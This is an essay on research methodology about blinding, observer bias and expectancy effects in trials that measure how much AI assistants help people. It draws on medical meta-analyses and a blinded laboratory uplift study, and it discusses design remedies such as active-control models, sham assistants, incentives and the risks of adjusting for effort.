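Lack of blinding could exaggerate the effect in half of all trials, with an ROR of 0.7, and understate it by as much in the other half, with an ROR of 1.43. The average ROR, calculated on the logarithmic scale, would then be 1, even though every trial was badly biased. This could happen if control participants were resentful in some trials and determined to do well in others.

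For subjective outcomes in ROBES, the unadjusted average ROR was 0.83, but the bias varied. On the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation was 0.19 between meta-analyses and a further 0.22 between trials within a meta-analysis. Taking these estimates as exact, a rough calculation puts the ROR for 95% of individual trials between 0.47 and 1.47. By the same calculation, lack of blinding would make the treatment look less effective than it is in about a quarter of trials. Savović and colleagues likewise conclude that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable for these outcomes.

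That spread may be overstated, because unblinded trials can also vary more for reasons unrelated to blinding. MetaBLIND had too little data to show whether lack of blinding increases the variation. But this uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the spread is zero, so an average across trials can't show that a particular trial is unbiased.

### What carries over to AI trials

The medical results are arguably relevant to AI trials because patients and programmers in unblinded trials both know which arm they are in. They can hope, despair, drop out or look for help elsewhere, and medicine has by far the most evidence on how much this changes results. The average distortion in medical trials seems modest, with a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) generally between 0.8 and 1. If AI trials were similar, a large uplift measured by blinded graders would remain after correcting for this distortion, but an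 uplift of a few points might not.

Medical trials and AI trials are probably not similar enough for estimates of exaggeration in one to apply to the other. Working for another hour can improve a student's memo, whereas concentrating during a blood test can't lower a patient's cholesterol. Pitre and colleagues suggest that differences in care are unlikely to bias an open trial much if no other effective treatment exists, or if the researchers strictly control its use. In an AI trial, extra effort and a second chatbot are both effective treatments in this sense, and participants can often use them without the researchers' knowledge. A supervised test with a short time limit comes closer to meeting Pitre's conditions than several weeks of programming at home.

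The medical averages also come mostly from drug trials, which made up 65% of the trials in MetaBLIND. Using a chatbot is more like having acupuncture or physiotherapy, where participants knowingly take part in a session and may have strong opinions about it beforehand. Page and colleagues report that, for subjective outcomes, lack of patient blinding exaggerated effects by 0.67 standard deviations in non-drug trials but hardly at all in drug trials. The overall averages could therefore be too low for AI. But because this difference was in subjective outcomes, it is a better reason to distrust AI users' self-reports than to correct their marks by any particular amount.

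When researchers select meta-analyses for these comparisons, they have to leave out every question on which no trial was blinded, as is the case for nearly all questions about AI assistants. Moustgaard and colleagues also note that reviewers may be more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when their results are similar. The medical average therefore describes questions on which blinding was possible but not always used, and where it may have mattered less than usual.

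Even a precise ROR would be the wrong correction for the employer in the invented example, because it would remove the 6 points due to belief, and she wants to count those.

AI researchers could calculate their own ROR only for systems that work in the background, such as spam filters. Users of these systems have little reason to try harder or give up when they learn that the system is on, so the ROR would probably be close to 1, and researchers would learn little from it about assistants that people work with for hours.

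## What does blinding the outcome assessors achieve?

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, but researchers can usually hide which arm the work came from when someone else grades it. This removes observer bias, which occurs when assessors score the same work differently because they know the arm.

Suppose the grader in the memo trial expects chatbots to improve legal writing. She reaches a short paragraph that could be read as concise or thin. If she knows the student had the chatbot, she may decide it is concise. She can do this honestly, because the paragraph is a borderline case and she chooses the reading that seems more likely to her.

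We can split a memo's mark into its real quality, Q, and the grader's leniency, g. The difference between the arms is then

(Q_AI − Q_control) + (g_AI − g_control)

A grader who doesn't know which arm a memo came from can't favour one arm over the other. Adding 2 points to every memo wouldn't change the difference between the arms, but adding 3 points to the AI arm's memos and 1 point to the control arm's would turn a real 7-point advantage for the AI arm into 9 points. Even with blinded graders, the measured difference still includes any effect of the students' beliefs on their work.

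### The size of the bias

The most direct way to measure observer bias is to have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows the treatment and one who does not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that did this for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The same group also reviewed trials that scored outcomes on a scale and, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014), trials that measured the time until an event. Page and colleagues list the results of all three reviews together.

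| Outcome | Unblinded compared with blinded assessment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Score on a scale | Effect larger by 0.23 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two arms. In all three reviews, assessors who knew who had received the treatment made it look more effective. The memo trial's standard deviation was 12 points, so a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would account for 2.8 points of the 7-point uplift, with an interval of 0.7 to 4.8 points.

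In the 2012 review, assessors who knew the treatment rated both groups more favorably than blinded assessors did, especially patients who had received the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups.

A few misjudged cases can distort a yes-or-no result, so good agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are unbiased. Suppose 30 of the 55 memos in each arm deserve to pass, but a grader who knows the arms also passes three borderline memos from the AI arm. The AI arm then has 22 failures and the control arm 25, so the odds ratio for failure falls from 1 to (22/33) ÷ (25/30) = 0.80, although the grader misjudged fewer than 3% of the memos. In the real trials, changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors disagreed about many more patients than that (22% in the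 median trial with such data), but most of the disagreements cancelled out.

The bias doesn't always favour the new treatment. The ratio of odds ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 between trials. A trial at the high end tested a drug for an eye infection, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues think its assessors probably favoured the established intravenous version over the new oral one. They therefore advise against using their average to correct a trial's result. Graders in AI trials could also lean either way, since some may be impressed by work done with a chatbot's help and others may consider it cheating.

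These findings appear to conflict with the MetaBLIND study in the previous section. That study compared different trials and found no average exaggeration when the assessors of subjective outcomes were unblinded (1.01, 0.86 to 1.18). For subjective outcomes, comparisons within a trial deserve more weight, because the blinded and unblinded assessors see the same patients and the quality of the trial can't explain the difference. Pitre and colleagues likewise rate the evidence on yes-or-no outcomes as moderate when it comes from within trials and low when it comes from comparing trials.

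The within-trial evidence has weaknesses too. In one heart trial, a cardiologist interviewed and graded the patients for the unblinded assessment. For the blinded one, an assistant did the interviews and a cardiologist only graded, so the two assessments may have differed for reasons other than blinding. All 21 trials had such complications, and trials that use two sets of assessors may be unusual. The intervals from the two kinds of study also overlap, so an average exaggeration of the odds ratio by about 10% would be consistent with both.

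None of the 21 trials had a clearly objective outcome such as death. The bias was large when the outcome was clearly subjective (0.55, 0.32 to 0.95) and small or absent when it was moderately subjective (0.93, 0.56 to 1.54), though the difference could be due to chance. A grader's overall impression of a memo is clearly subjective, while a count of correctly cited statutes is more objective.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues think assessors can be blinded in nearly all trials, with little effort compared with running the trial. Yet *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, a review of trials in general medical journals, found that researchers often don't do it. In some trials, blinded assessors assess only a sample of the patients, to confirm that the unblinded assessments are sound. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this because such a sample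 is too small to reveal the bias.

### A blinded laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its survey of participants' beliefs, also blinded its assessors thoroughly. It ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work that resembles the steps of making a virus. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, with harmless materials and no technical instruction from staff. The control arm had internet access with AI tools blocked. The AI arm had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

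The two arms worked in separate rooms, so anyone who collected a sample in person would have known which arm it came from. Hong and colleagues had two coordinators, whom they called sample couriers, collect the samples. The couriers took no part in designing the study, assessing the outcomes or analysing the data. All other staff, including the investigators and the statistician, were blinded.

Each participant had a pseudonym for everyday use, such as "Wise Wolf", and a secret code used only for handing in samples. A staff member who came to know Wise Wolf therefore couldn't recognize Wise Wolf's samples. The couriers also mixed samples from both arms into batches before assessment, because staff might otherwise have worked out the arm from when a sample arrived.

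Instruments supplied most of the measurements, and fixed thresholds determined what counted as success, so there was little room for observer bias even without blinding. But people still operate the instruments and decide whether a strange reading justifies a second run. If they knew which arm a reading came from, they might repeat runs more often for one arm than the other.

Participants also had some part in the assessment, because in two of the five tasks they submitted their own results for staff to verify. Staff can catch a wrong result by verifying it, but they can't verify a result that a discouraged participant never submitted.

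### Why it matters when the threshold changed

Hong and colleagues registered the trial before the participants began. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the start, but wrote both the plan and the analysis code before anyone linked the results to the arms. They made an important change after the study had ended but before unblinding, when they lowered the threshold for success in the virus production task to a fifth of its original value. They said the limited materials they had given participants made the original threshold unrealistic, and they matched the new one to what their own staff could achieve.

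Participants had to complete this task and two others to succeed on the trial's primary outcome, so the change could have affected the main result. As an invented example, suppose 6 people in each arm passed at the old threshold, while 14 in the AI arm and 9 in the control arm passed at the new one. A researcher who could see the arms and hoped to find uplift would have a motive to prefer the new threshold, and could sincerely believe she was choosing it for the practical reasons. A blinded researcher would see only that total passes had risen from 12 to 23. She might welcome this because a trial with more successes is more informative, but she couldn't choose the threshold to help one arm.

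This protection covers only the decisions made before unblinding. So few people completed the tasks that Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis combining all five. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They report that they hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less trust than the planned ones.

### What the trial found

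The primary outcome was completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Almost nobody managed all three.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 |

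The primary result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because its interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The cell culture result is more encouraging for AI but not conclusive. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, which makes the p-values smaller than those of the usual two-sided test, and they did not adjust for testing several tasks. The clearest result also excludes everyone who attended fewer than 35 sessions, so it does not compare the full randomized groups.

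Blinding the assessors makes it very unlikely that favourable grading produced the difference in cell culture. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the AI's advice and how much from the confidence participants got from having it.

### Effort and dropout

Before random assignment, everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The training sensibly gave both arms the same basic skills, but it also gave the future controls a good idea of what they would miss. Hong and colleagues then asked participants to rate their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and described the two arms' scores as similar.

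| Average rating | Control arm, week 1 | AI arm, week 1 | Control arm, week 8 | AI arm, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Performance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The effort and frustration scores are some evidence against a widespread loss of morale among the controls, who reported working at least as hard as the AI arm. But the averages are imprecise. If about 64 people in each arm answered in week 8, the 95% interval for the difference in effort runs from about 1 point lower in the AI arm to 0.4 points higher.

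The arms' performance ratings differed by 0.8 points in week 1. That is about half a standard deviation, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large if most participants answered. The paper doesn't state whether a high score meant good or bad performance, so it's unclear which arm felt more successful.

A bigger limitation is that participants rated only the tasks they had worked on that day. Someone who gave up on a difficult task and spent the session on an easier one could still report high effort. Participants also rated their own effort knowing which arm they were in, and a control participant may call an hour of searching hard work when an AI user would call an hour of prompting easy.

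In Hong's trial, 64 of the 76 controls and 64 of the 77 AI users met the attendance criteria. This is reassuring because *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a review in which controls dropped out significantly more often than treated patients when participants weren't blinded. Hong's trial shows no sign of this, although with so few dropouts it could have missed a difference of about ten percentage points. The reasons for falling short may also have differed between the arms. The 12 controls may have been disappointed, and the 13 AI users may have found the work too hard. The main analysis at least keeps all of them in their original arms and counts those who dropped out as not having completed the tasks.

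Participants can also attend every session without persisting at every task. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more AI users than controls reached the step. AI users were also more likely to start a task. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI helped people over the initial obstacles, such as finding out which materials they needed. That is plausible, but participants who believe they have expert help may also be more willing to start. Blinded assessors can confirm that a participant reached a step, but they can't determine why the participant attempted it.

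In cell culture, the median participant needed three attempts to succeed with AI and four without it. If AI users had succeeded mainly because confidence kept them trying, they would probably have needed more attempts than the controls. Confidence could still have made them more careful on each attempt.

The primary result showed no benefit, so expectancy effects can't have created a false benefit there, but rivalry among the controls could have hidden a real one.

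### When the work reveals the arm

Graders who are not told which arm a participant was in may still know it from the work. Students who paste a chatbot's sentences into a memo also copy its stock phrases, tidy headings and closing summaries. AI-written code may have a comment above every line, or handle errors that a hurried programmer would have ignored. A vial of cells, by contrast, looks the same whether or not a chatbot helped to grow it.

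Medical researchers have the same problem when a treatment leaves visible traces. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials whose assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment. An AI trial with recognizable memos would also count as unblinded, even if its report said that the graders were blinded.

Style can also mislead a grader who doesn't suspect which arm a memo came from. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, warn that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or wordiness. Blinding can't fix this, because a grader who gives a memo extra marks for sounding confident is measuring the wrong thing rather than favouring an arm. She needs a marking scheme that rewards correct law and sound advice.

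### Hiding the arm from graders

Some precautions take little effort. Researchers can remove author names, editing histories and timestamps from documents, and names and messages from a program's change history. They can also give every file a random code and shuffle the files before grading. Shuffling prevents a grader from marking all the AI-assisted memos in one sitting, when she may be tired or unusually generous.

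A grader who reads all 110 memos may still notice that about half of them sound alike. Splitting the memos among several graders makes the pattern harder to spot, but some graders are stricter than others, so each should mark equal numbers from both arms. A colleague who knows the assignments can arrange this.

Researchers can also help hide which group a participant was in by converting every memo to plain text in the same font and using a program to give all the code the same spacing and layout. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from surgery, a study in which researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures so that surgeons couldn't tell which implant a patient had. The surgeons' quality ratings were as reliable as with unaltered X-rays, and rating was no harder.

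However, graders can agree perfectly and still miss part of the benefit if the alteration removes something that matters. Clear headings help a client find the advice she needs, and good comments help the next programmer. If 2 of the 7 points of uplift come from better organization, for example, a grader who sees only plain text may report an uplift of 5 points, because the researchers have removed a real benefit along with the clue to which group produced the work.

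Having an AI system rewrite every memo in the same style would better hide which arm each memo came from, but would probably distort the comparison more. The rewriting might correct the control students' grammar and clarify their arguments, giving them some of the help that the trial was supposed to withhold.

A reasonable compromise is to grade the work twice. One set of graders marks the legal content from plain text, and another marks the presentation from the original. The content marks are then better protected from observer bias, and readers can see how much of the total uplift comes from the presentation marks, which are more exposed to it.

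For code, automated tests can replace part of the grader's judgement, because knowing who wrote a program can't change whether it passes. The researchers should write the tests before they see any submissions, so that they can't choose tests that suit one arm. But tests cover only what the people writing them thought of, and code can pass them all while being slow, insecure or hard to maintain. Using a language model as the grader doesn't remove the risk of bias, because it may respond to style just as a person does.

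### Asking graders to guess

Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess which arm each memo came from. The graders' accuracy will depend on the model, the task and how much participants rewrite, so accuracy in one trial is a poor guide to accuracy in another.

The amount of bias depends on how often graders suspect AI in each arm and on what they do about it. Suppose they suspect it in 70% of the AI arm's memos and 20% of the control arm's, and add 3 points whenever they do. The AI arm gains 2.1 points on average and the control arm 0.6, so the uplift is 1.5 points too high. In general,

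bias = (*r* − *f*) × *b*

where *r* is the share of AI memos that graders suspect, *f* is the share of control memos that they suspect, and *b* is the number of points they add. If they deduct points instead, *b* is negative and the trial understates the uplift.

Graders in this example are right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. That figure alone doesn't show that style revealed which memos had AI, because if the chatbot improves memos, a grader can do better than chance by guessing that the good ones had AI. The memo trial had average marks of 68 and 61 and a standard deviation of 12. If marks follow a bell curve, a grader who guesses "AI" for every memo above 64.5 will be right about 61% of the time without noticing anything about style.

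Researchers should ask graders to guess which work was done with AI and to give their reasons. "It sounded like a chatbot" suggests that the blinding failed, while "it was very good" may not. Researchers should ask only after the marks are final, because the question would prompt graders to look for signs of AI. A separate group of readers could also guess without grading the work, so that marks they gave can't influence their guesses.

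Correcting for failed blinding by comparing only memos that graders thought came from the same arm can introduce a new bias. If graders associate AI with quality, the control memos they mistake for AI-assisted ones will be unusually good, and the AI-assisted memos they mistake for control memos will be unusually poor. Comparing memos within either guessed arm would then make the chatbot look less useful than it is.

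A better check is to measure *b* directly. Researchers can give copies of the same memos to two randomly chosen groups of graders and tell only one group that the students used AI. This is possible because a memo, unlike a patient, can go through the same assessment any number of times. Some of those statements about AI use would be false, so the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards. If the two groups give nearly the same marks, it matters much less whether graders can recognize a chatbot's prose.

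## Which other designs reduce or measure expectancy effects?

Blinding the graders doesn't change how participants behave, so researchers have to address expectancy effects before anyone grades the work. They can hide part of the comparison from participants or give both arms the same reasons to work hard. If expectations still differ, they can try to measure how much the difference affects the results.

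### Comparing two AI models

Researchers can hide which chatbot participants are using, even though they can't hide that participants are using one. In the memo trial, both arms could use the same chat window, labelled "Assistant", with a leading model behind it in one arm and an older model in the other. Everyone would have AI, so the arms would start with similar expectations and no student would feel left out. The older model would be an active control, a comparison condition that offers some real help.

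This design estimates the difference between the two models, not the uplift over having no AI. Suppose students average 68 with the leading model, 65 with the older one and 61 with neither. The difference between the models is 3 points, although the leading model's uplift is 7. If the older model's advice were so bad that its users averaged 58, the difference would be 10 points, which is more than the uplift. The design is therefore suitable for choosing between two models, but not for deciding whether to buy a chatbot at all.

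*ChatBench* (2025) compared GPT-4o with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, as assistants for people answering questions. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) studied two methods for matching people with a language model, which participants knew only as A and B. Participants rated the models each method chose for them, and hiding the names kept a model's reputation from affecting the ratings. But they also saw how much each method had cost before rating the models, so price may have influenced some ratings.

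Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. Tasks took an average of 601 seconds without AI and 414 seconds with it, a reduction of 31%. Among the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 12.3% reduction in task time. The 31% figure may include an expectancy effect, because it compares people who knew they had AI with people who knew they didn't. The 12.3% figure is less likely to include one, because everyone in that comparison knew they had AI.

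That protection depends on translators not knowing how good their model is supposed to be. They would learn this from a famous model name or from using the model. Merali gave participants a practice task to let them see how well their model performed, and those with a good model then had reason to trust it more. Researchers may be willing to count trust based on a model's performance as part of its effect, but participants' expectations are no longer equal across the arms.

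A second experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), tested 13 models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Access to AI raised the graded quality of their work by 0.34 standard deviations, but better models didn't raise it further. Merali concludes that people stop improving their work once it is good enough. The experiment can't distinguish this from two other explanations that would produce the same pattern. Some of the gain may have come from the confidence that every AI user gets from having an assistant, or even the weakest model may have given all the help that mattered.

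Better models saved time in that experiment, about 8% for each year of progress. However, the calculation appears to treat control participants, who had no AI, as if they had used a model from November 2022. If so, the 8% is partly a comparison with no AI and is less protected from expectancy effects than it seems.

### Sham assistants

The shams described earlier worked silently in the background, so they were much easier to create than an imitation chatbot would be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether chatbots help novices with computer-based biology problems. It lists expectancy effects among its limitations and explains that no placebo for a language model exists.

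A placebo is more realistic for AI systems with one narrow job. During a colonoscopy, for example, software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen, and a sham version could mark harmless spots instead. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a review, lists a Chinese trial with 962 patients as double-blind. The detection rate was 34% with the AI and 28% without it, an odds ratio of 1.36 (1.03 to 1.79).

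Two trials that the review doesn't describe as blinded found differences of 6 percentage points in England and 14 in Italy. The patients and hospitals differed too, so we can't tell from these figures how much blinding mattered.

Shams usually require researchers to deceive participants, and disciplines disagree about whether this is acceptable. Collins (2026) explains in *The AI behind the curtain* that experimental economists who lie to participants can't expect to publish their results, whereas psychologists often use deception and explain it afterwards. Human-computer interaction has no rule against it either.

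The economists' objection is mainly practical. People who suspect a trick behave differently, which can spoil the experiment. They also remember being tricked, and many participants on recruitment websites do one study after another, so one team's fake AI may damage the data in another team's later, honest study. Collins argues that researchers have less excuse for fake AI now that they can easily use a real language model, though he doesn't reject every kind of deception.

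That argument works against researchers who fake an AI because they can't build one or want to control its errors, but not against a sham meant to measure the effect of belief, because a real model would also help participants with the task. The objection about suspicion still applies, since a sham measures very little if participants see through it.

Researchers can avoid lying by telling everyone that some of the assistants work and others don't, as drug researchers do in consent forms for placebo-controlled trials. But participants who think their assistant may be useless will probably put less effort into using it. The antidepressant trials suggested that such doubt can make a useful treatment look worse than it is.

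### Hiding the hypothesis

The easiest precaution against demand characteristics is to describe the study neutrally, for example by inviting students to "a study of legal writing". This probably achieves little alone, because in the experiments on hints discussed earlier, telling people the hypothesis changed their behaviour only slightly.

Hiding the comparison from participants should reduce expectancy effects more. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), participants supervised drones with an AI assistant's help in a game. The assistant had two versions, but participants didn't know this, so none of them could feel that others had a better one. They also didn't see their scores, which made it harder for them to judge how much the assistant was helping.

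Researchers could also hide the AI arm from the controls. They would invite the controls to a study of legal writing, give them a list of permitted tools and mention the chatbot only afterwards. Controls who don't know about the AI arm can't try to beat it or resent being left out of it. Participants in the AI arm would still know they had AI, so their expectations could still affect the results.

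An ethics board would have to accept that the control group agreed to take part without knowing the study's full purpose. Withholding information is less controversial than lying, and the economists' ban applies to active lies. The secret would also be hard to keep in a law school, where students from the two arms might talk to each other. The control group would still need a rule against using chatbots, which could make them suspicious, although law students are used to such rules in exams.

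### Persuasion trials

In a trial that compares arguments written by people with arguments written by an AI, researchers can hide the source from readers, because an argument can change a reader's mind even if she doesn't know who wrote it. If readers report their own opinions, they are also the outcome assessors, so hiding the source blinds both participants and assessors. But readers still know whether they have read an argument, so a comparison with people who read nothing remains unblinded.

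Live conversations are harder to disguise, because an AI may reply too quickly or too neatly. Researchers can slow its replies and tell all participants that their partner may be a person or an AI, which is true and gives both arms the same information. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) told participants much the same, but also asked them to judge which they had. People in a persuasion trial don't have that task, so they would probably be less suspicious.

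Researchers can also vary the label separately from the source. Collins describes a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who told people that a response came from a human or an AI, regardless of which had written it. Their finding is the paper's title, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. This design fills all four cells of the table used earlier to separate the tool from the belief. The result shows that believing a response came from AI can reduce its benefit. A trial that compared correctly labelled AI and human responses would therefore have understated how much the AI's words could help.

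Hiding the source of persuasive messages from readers doesn't blind the people who use AI to write them. If a trial measures how much a chatbot helps campaign volunteers, the volunteers know they have it and may work harder as a result. Like blinding the grader of a memo, hiding the source keeps readers' views of AI from affecting how they judge the text, but it doesn't remove the effect of any extra effort by the writers.

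### Giving both arms the same reasons to work

Paying both arms for results gives disappointed controls a financial reason to keep trying. In the 2025 experiment, Merali paid $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of at least 5 out of 7. The terms were the same for everyone, but the bonus was harder to earn without AI, since controls averaged 3.3 and AI users 3.9.

A bonus for high scores can give one arm more incentive to try than the other. Suppose the bonus is $15, and another half-hour of work would raise an AI user's chance of earning it from 30% to 50%, and a control participant's from 10% to 15%. The half-hour is worth an average of $3 to the AI user and 75 cents to the control participant. Researchers could reduce this difference by paying for every additional point, or by rewarding the best third of each arm so that control participants compete only with one another.

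Larger rewards have a drawback too, because they give control participants more reason to cheat by using AI. Paskov and colleagues note that secret AI use may be less of a problem when participants have little to gain from doing well. Such participants may also not try very hard, so researchers have to weigh the risk of cheating against the risk of low effort.

Fixing the working time stops participants from putting in more hours in one arm than in the other. It doesn't ensure they concentrate equally hard, and it hides any time the chatbot saves unless students use that time to improve their memos. A fixed time is better for testing what a novice can achieve in an afternoon than for testing whether AI makes lawyers more productive.

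Researchers can make control participants less resentful by promising them the AI after the trial. Kelly and colleagues recommend this out of fairness. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that companies can do something similar when they introduce a tool in stages. Few companies can give a new tool to everyone at once, so deciding the order by lottery takes little extra effort. But employees who know that AI is coming next month may put off work it would help with. Once everyone has the tool, the researchers also lose their control arm and can't measure longer-term effects.

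Both arms should also use similar software. If AI users get a chatbot inside an excellent new editor while controls get a plain text box, the measured effect of the chatbot will include the benefits of the editor. Kelly and colleagues recommend giving controls the same layout with the AI features disabled. This isolates the effect of the AI well, but participants can still tell which arm they are in, and a greyed-out chat panel may keep reminding controls of what they are missing. An ordinary search box in its place would probably be better.

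### Randomizing people or tasks

When researchers randomize tasks instead of people, as METR did, nobody has to go without AI for the whole trial, which should reduce resentment. Comparing each person's work with and without AI also removes differences in ability between people, so researchers need fewer participants.

This design's weakness is that participants can shift effort from one condition to the other. Suppose AI makes no difference and every task normally takes 100 minutes. A developer who likes AI saves her most alert hours for the tasks that allow it, so those take 95 minutes and the others take 105. The trial shows a time saving of almost 10%. If AI users and controls were different people, the same enthusiasm might cut the AI users' time to 95 minutes, but it wouldn't take effort away from the controls' tasks, which would still take 100 minutes, so the trial would show a saving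 of 5%.

Researchers can limit expectancy effects by fixing the order of tasks and waiting until the developer starts each task to tell her whether she can use AI. She then can't save her best hours for tasks with AI, though she can still give up sooner on tasks without it.

People also carry what they learn from one condition into the next. In one version of the *ChatBench* study, users answered each question alone before answering it with the chatbot. This design compares the same person's answers to the same question with and without AI, but the researchers thought a first attempt might change how people used the AI. So they let other users go straight to the chatbot, as people usually do in real life.

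A trial could test for shifted effort by giving some people AI on every task, some on none and the rest on a random half. If people in the mixed group do better on their AI tasks than people who always have AI, and worse on their other tasks than people who never have it, they are probably shifting effort from the other tasks to the AI tasks. This design needs many more participants.

### Recording expectations and effort

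The simplest way to find out what participants expect is to ask them. Before assignment, researchers can ask each student what mark she thinks she would get with the chatbot and without it. They can repeat the questions once she knows which arm she is in, and again during the trial. The first answers can't depend on the assignment, so comparing the later answers with them shows whether the assignment raised or lowered her expectations, and whether they changed with experience.

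These questions take a few minutes, but they may lead participants to guess the hypothesis. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random half of the participants. METR collected some of this information by asking the developers in its study for forecasts.

As with the word puzzles, a correlation between expectations and results wouldn't show that optimism helped, because optimists may have more experience with chatbots and be better at using them.

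Participants can also reveal their expectations through their choices. *Selective trials* (2012) proposes letting people give up something, such as part of their fee, to improve their chance of receiving the treatment. A keen developer might then have an 80% chance of getting AI on each task, and a less keen one a 50% chance. Because assignment is still random, researchers can fairly compare tasks with and without AI among people who made the same choice, and see whether AI helps keen developers more than reluctant ones.

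This design could have helped METR's follow-up keep its keenest developers, but it makes a trial harder to explain and doesn't show that keenness causes a larger benefit.

Researchers can use activity logs to check whether controls gave up early or AI users stayed late. Kelly and colleagues recommend recording when people start and finish, how long they are active or idle, how often they query the AI and revise their work, and their mouse and keyboard activity. Software can collect most of this easily, but researchers can't tell from the logs whether someone who isn't typing is thinking or waiting for the chatbot. Participants who know they are being logged may also try to look busy.

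### Changing expectations on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of expectations directly by giving everyone in the AI arm the same chatbot but randomly varying how they describe it. They might tell half the students that it does well on legal exams and the other half that it sometimes invents cases. Both statements can be true, so the researchers don't have to lie.

Suppose students who read the favourable description expect a mark of 72 and get 68.5, while the others expect 67 and get 67.5. The first group expected 5 more points and scored 1 more, so each extra point expected raised the actual mark by 0.2 points. If the average expected mark is 10 points higher in the AI arm than in the control arm, expectations might account for 0.2 × 10 = 2 of the 7 points of uplift.

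This calculation assumes that the description affects marks only by changing what students expect to score. But a warning about invented cases may also prompt them to check citations, which improves the memo. The calculation also assumes that each additional point of expectation has the same effect, even in the control arm, where expectations can't change how ambitiously students use the chatbot because they don't have one.

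A bigger obstacle is the number of participants needed. If the standard deviation is 12 marks, researchers would need more than 2,000 students per description for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-mark difference. Only three of the studies that Paskov and colleagues covered had more than 1,000 participants in total. Researchers can use a small trial to rule out a very large effect of expectations, but not to measure a modest one.

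The descriptions also have to change people's expectations, which Kloft's experiments showed is difficult. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) gave two groups of 24 people different descriptions of an AI writing assistant. It deliberately recruited people who knew little about such tools, because experienced users often have fixed ideas about them. Recruiting inexperienced users makes the experiment more likely to work, but the results may not apply to professionals who use AI every day.

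Researchers can vary expectations more strongly by deceiving participants. Collins describes a study by Khadpe and colleagues (2020) in which people chatted with human workers posing as an AI. The researchers told some participants that the AI was modelled on a toddler and others that it was modelled on a trained professional.

Researchers can measure demand characteristics, rather than expectations, with demand treatments, the deliberate hints that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested. In each arm, they would tell some students that they expect high marks from people in that condition and others that they expect low marks. Suppose the AI arm averages 69 after the high-marks hint and 67 after the low-marks hint, and the control arm averages 62 and 60. The smallest uplift consistent with these results is 67 − 62 = 5 points, and the largest is 69 − 60 = 9.

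Apart from chance error, the true uplift lies between these bounds only if the hints influence students at least as strongly as the trial's ordinary cues. That is less certain in a long, supervised trial. The bounds also don't account for students' own confidence in the chatbot or any disappointment at not having it. Kelly and colleagues' guidelines for AI trials don't include demand treatments.

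### Why adjusting for effort can mislead

Comparing only people who worked equally long, to remove the effect of effort, can give a badly wrong answer because the group assignment itself may have changed who kept working.

Suppose each arm has 20 strong students and 20 weak ones, and the researchers don't know which are which. The chatbot adds 5 points to anyone's mark, and staying for the full three hours adds another 5. Strong students always stay, but weak students stay only if they have the chatbot.

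| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strong students | 70 (all stay) | 75 (all stay) |
| 20 weak students | 45 (all leave early) | 55 (all stay) |
| Average of everyone | 57.5 | 65 |
| Average of those who stay | 70 | 65 |

Comparing all students gives an uplift of 7.5 points, of which 5 come from the chatbot itself and 2.5 from half the AI arm staying longer than they otherwise would have. Comparing only those who stayed gives a difference of −5 points, so a chatbot that helps every student appears to harm them.

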